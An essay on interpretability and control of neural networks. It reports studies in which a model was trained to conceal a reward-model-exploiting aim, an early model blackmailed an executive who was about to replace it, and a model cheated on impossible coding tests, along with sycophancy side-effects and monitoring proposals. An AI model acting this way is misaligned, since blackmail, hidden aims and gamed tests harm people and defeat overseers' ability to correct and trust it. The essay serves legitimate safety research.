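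In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward connects explanation to control. He argues that to explain something is to say how it would have been different if its causes had been different. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, provided the intervention affects Y only through X. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle down by hand won't cause one. Falling air pressure does help explain the storm, because with different pressure the weather would have been different.

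So on Woodward's account, an explanation is the kind of information a person needs to control something, but having it may not be enough. The moon explains the tides, but nobody can move the moon. Explanations also hold only within limits. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it until the weight is heavy enough to deform it, and someone who knows only the rule will be wrong about heavier weights. We should therefore expect an explanation of a network to give control over the changes it describes, within the range where it holds, and perhaps over nothing else.

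### Weinberger's plea

In *A Plea for Inexplicability* (*Sociologica*, 2023), David Weinberger, a former philosophy professor who writes about technology, is suspicious of the link between explanation and mastery. He thinks Western culture treats the world as a resource to control. In his view, explanations help people manipulate things and support the belief that being rational entitles them to do so, which makes anything inexplicable look like a failure.

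Weinberger points out that most of life is inexplicable. Engineers could predict to within minutes when a space probe would fly past Pluto, but nobody can fully explain why particular people are at a street crossing on a given morning. The causes of such events are too many and too tangled to trace. Machine learning can find useful patterns in these events without producing a rule that a person could apply. When people say of a model "we don't know how it works", he is more struck that it works. He hopes this will give people a kind of mastery without the usual arrogance.

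He doesn't oppose interpretability research, which he thinks can help fight bias. His argument is about what to conclude when that research fails, and he is right that failing to explain a model doesn't make it useless. He is less convincing when he says inexplicability is a property of the universe while explicability isn't. He calls explanations tools, so explicability and inexplicability should both depend on who is explaining and for what purpose, much as opacity in Humphreys' definition depends on the observer.

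"It works" usually means it has worked so far, which is good enough for a program that recommends books but less reassuring when a failure could be dangerous.

### Finding a fact and changing it

If explaining a network straightforwardly gave control over it, learning where the network stores a fact would show engineers where to change that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, which was small for its time.

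They located facts by *causal tracing*, a version of activation patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues had developed. It works as follows.

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run the prompt again, but add random noise to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
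3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one place in the network, and see how far the probability recovers.

The tracing effect of that place is

P(Seattle | noise, activations restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

If restoring the activations in some layer raised the probability back to 0.6, the effect would be 0.599, and researchers would conclude that those activations carry much of the information about the Space Needle's location.

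*Editing* changes the weights instead. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, alters one block of weights in one layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. A good edit also has to produce the same answer when the prompt is reworded, such as from "is located in" to "is situated in", without changing answers about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit.

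Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing on 652 facts that the model knew. Edits did not work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects, as they would have if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, the one ROME normally edits. The layer edited accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

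Part of the reason may be that the edits nearly always worked, which left little variation for tracing to predict. They achieved 99% of the possible increase in probability in layer 6 and over 96% in the other layers tested, except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in success on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

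They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. An edit to one layer can override information that builds up in others. In Woodward's terms, tracing shows what would happen if we restored certain activations, while an editor needs to know what would happen if we changed certain weights. A correct answer to the first question may not answer the second.

Tracing still gave editors some useful information. It helped reveal that the model retrieves facts at the last word of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it targets that word. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts about simple facts, and they warn that their results may not hold for larger models.

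### Steering without understanding

Most people control language models without being able to explain how they work. Someone who wants a shorter answer asks for one. Developers train a model on examples of good answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights without anyone knowing what each adjustment does. Researchers who study a model's internals hope to control it more precisely by changing its activations directly, a method called *steering*.

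*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, doing what the user asked and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method could not get a high score by making the model talk only about the bridge.

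Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text, using a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection (out of 1) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask for the concept in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: train a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: train one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
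| Difference in means: subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder: use the feature labelled with the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting did best by a wide margin, and sparse autoencoders did badly at both tasks. The probe was one of the best methods for detecting a concept and one of the worst for producing it, which shows that an internal state, like the barometer's needle, can be an excellent sign of something and a poor way to change it. When Wu and colleagues chose autoencoder features by how well they detected each concept, instead of by their labels, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

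The autoencoders' defenders replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. An automatic process had labeled each feature by looking at the text that activates it, and Wu and colleagues admit that such labels are often shallow. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, instead kept features that had a suitable effect on the model's output, which nearly tripled the autoencoders' steering scores. The autoencoders then beat every other activation-based method in one layer of the larger model and reached about 91% of the best such method's score in another. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, also improved steering in three models by selecting features for their effect on the next word.

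Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels by matching features to the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. From each site, they kept the 50 best matches that passed their other checks. For several sites, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA had done in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoders. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, presumably because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too.

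These replies disagree about whether researchers need to check a feature's effects in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised to find that skipping this check made only a modest difference, so a good description of when a feature is active can also be a fair guide to what it does. But *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes features by their effects as well as by what activates them. It reports that using these descriptions raised steering scores 23.2% above those of unselected features and 30.5% above those of Arad and colleagues' filter, which seems to imply that the filter did slightly worse than no selection in this test.

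So better explanations can improve steering, but in these tests they haven't made it better than prompting. Prompting has an advantage because developers train models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage", and AxBench found that stronger steering always made models worse at doing what the user had asked. But it is easy to ask a model to mention a bridge. A developer who suspects that a model has a hidden aim can't get rid of it by telling the model not to have one, because she has no reason to trust that it will comply.

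### An apple labelled "phone"

Control by training and prompting is also least reliable in situations that nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. If someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't revealed this. Knowing that the label had influenced the answer didn't explain why CLIP relied on the writing and not on the fruit. Researchers then found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made it easy to predict what CLIP would do with other labels.

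Kästner and Crook conclude that safety requires understanding how a model works as a whole, because people could not otherwise anticipate its behaviour in new situations. They point out that the European Union's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to understand the systems' capacities and limits and to be able to intervene. They expect an understanding of the whole model to allow precise changes as well as better predictions.

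The CLIP example is good evidence that explaining a model helps people predict its behaviour. Once testers knew about the neurons, they could try labels on other objects, and an airport that used such a model to look for weapons would know that stickers might fool it. The example is weaker evidence that an explanation lets people change a model precisely, because to stop CLIP from reading labels, engineers would have to alter neurons that may also help it recognise pictures. It also doesn't show that anyone needs to understand the whole model, since a fact about a few neurons was enough to make these predictions.

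### Finding a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether access to a model's internals helps people find an aim that the model conceals. They trained a language model on documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

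Four teams who didn't know the model's aim tried to find it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using between them behavioural tests, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer could, and failed.

This is some of the best evidence that looking beyond a model's behaviour can reveal what matters for safety. But the three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show how much the weights contributed. A team that came across the strange documents might have guessed the aim without examining any activations. The developers of a real model would normally have its training data too, but they might have far more of it to search, and nobody would have written documents that spell out the problem.

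The teams only had to find the aim, but what they learned was also useful for removing it, because they could trace the aim to particular documents. A developer could leave those documents out and retrain the model without knowing which neurons the aim had affected.

### Desperation and calm

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of researchers identifying a model's internal states and then using them to change its dangerous behaviour. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then subtracted the average activations for all the emotions from the average for each one, much as in concept injection. This gave them a pattern for "desperate", another for "calm", and so on. They also removed components common in emotionally neutral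 text.

The patterns responded to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the stated dose rose from safe to dangerous, though the wording stayed almost the same. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that such patterns don't show that the model feels anything.

In one test, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It could learn from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early version of the model, never released, blackmailed someone in 22% of trials across scenarios of this kind. The released model rarely does this. Adding the "desperate" pattern at 5% of the typical size of the activations raised the early version's rate to 72%. Adding "calm"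 or subtracting "desperate" reduced it to zero.

In another experiment, the model had to write programs to pass tests that no legitimate solution could pass. As the strength of the "desperate" pattern went from −10% to +10%, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Strengthening the pattern could increase cheating without any sign of emotion in the model's written reasoning, so someone who read only the text would have missed the cause.

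These effects are large, and the researchers could predict the direction of many of them, but not all, from the name of the emotion.

- Some anger increased blackmail, but a lot of anger reduced it, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so had nothing left to threaten with.
- Reducing nervousness *increased* blackmail. The model became more confident and expressed fewer moral doubts.
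- Both happiness and sadness reduced blackmail.

In conversations where users pressured the model or made unlikely claims, adding "calm" also made it more likely to tell them what they wanted to hear, while subtracting "calm" made it harsher. A developer who used calm to prevent blackmail might therefore get a model that flatters its users.

So the researchers used the labels to choose which patterns to try, but they had to run experiments to learn what each one did at each strength. Luo Lab, a research group at Stanford, describes the study as a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention. It notes that every component of such a model can be inspected, but the principles by which the components work together remain unclear. The comparison with psychiatry seems fair, since a doctor may know that a drug reduces anxiety, and roughly at what dose, without knowing how it will affect a particular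 patient's judgement.

The patterns may be more useful as warnings than as controls. Anthropic suggests watching for signs of desperation or panic while a model is in use and checking its output more carefully when they appear. Because desperation can arise in many situations, this might catch problems that a list of forbidden actions would miss. Anthropic also warns that training models not to express emotions might teach them to hide the underlying states.

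### Whether to keep taking networks apart

Researchers disagree about how much effort to spend on this work. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that people should learn to understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Developers could scan a model for faults such as deception, try to correct them with further training, and scan it again to see whether the training had worked.

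Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied the next month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large networks are complex systems like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so a paragraph is unlikely to capture what the model does. A short explanation also tends to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

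Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field has a poor record. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, other researchers at the company said they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would shift some resources from analysing neurons and circuits to *representation engineering*, which studies and changes patterns spread across many neurons.

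The argument about length is strongest against a complete explanation of a model. It is weak against an explanation of one behaviour, which the CLIP researchers gave in a sentence or two. The argument about unusual cases is better, but representation engineering also describes a network in simplified terms, so it could miss those cases too. In AxBench, one representation engineering method scored only 0.127 for steering, below the sparse autoencoders. On the other hand, Sofroniew and colleagues' work with emotion patterns is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, because they changed the model's behaviour without tracing the circuits that connect desperation to blackmail.

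In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks in full to a "pragmatic" approach. They would choose practical safety problems, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks that don't depend on anyone finding an explanation convincing. This is sensible, since convincing explanations have often turned out to be wrong. But a team can measure progress only on problems it can already build a test for, and a model may have a hidden aim that nobody has thought to test for.

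Kim, Hewitt, Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose a different goal in the Google DeepMind paper *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. A model would explain itself in conversation, keeping track of what the user understands, as a good teacher does. They value this understanding for its own sake, but accept that it would be incomplete and that a deceptive model might mislead the user, so they recommend direct inspection when the stakes are high. They also imagine researchers questioning a model while altering its internal states, which would make it harder for the model to keep a false story consistent. Because models often misdescribe their own workings, the researchers would learn more from checking the answers against the alterations than from the answers themselves.

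Amodei and his critics want different kinds of control. A scan that reliably detected deception would be useful even if it didn't show how to remove the deception, because a developer could decide not to release the model. AxBench doesn't count against such a scan, since several methods that were bad at steering were good at detection. Hendrycks and Hiscott put more weight on changing models, which researchers have so far done mostly with simple methods and a lot of testing.

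### What the engineer can do with what she knows

Suppose an engineer learns that a certain state is usually active just before a programming assistant deletes a test. She can make the assistant stop and ask for permission whenever the state appears. This will work even if the state doesn't cause the deletion, as long as it remains a reliable sign of it.

If experiments show that weakening the state makes deletions less common, she can also change the assistant's behaviour. She then needs to know what else the change does, such as making the assistant refuse to delete files the user wants removed. She can't learn this from the name she gives the state or from a test that measures only deletions.

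To predict what the assistant will do with something it has never handled, such as a backup, she needs to know more about the mechanism. It would help to know, for example, how it weighs passing the tests against the user's likely objections, and whether it treats backups the same way. An explanation with this detail could give her something that prompting and ordinary testing can't, but this kind of explanation is the hardest to get, and researchers have few examples of it for large models.

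Or she might learn that the assistant got its goal from training examples that rewarded it for passing tests by any means. She could correct the examples and train a new version without finding the state. Taking away the assistant's permission to delete tests would require no explanation of its behavior, but if it still has the goal of making them pass, it may rewrite them instead.
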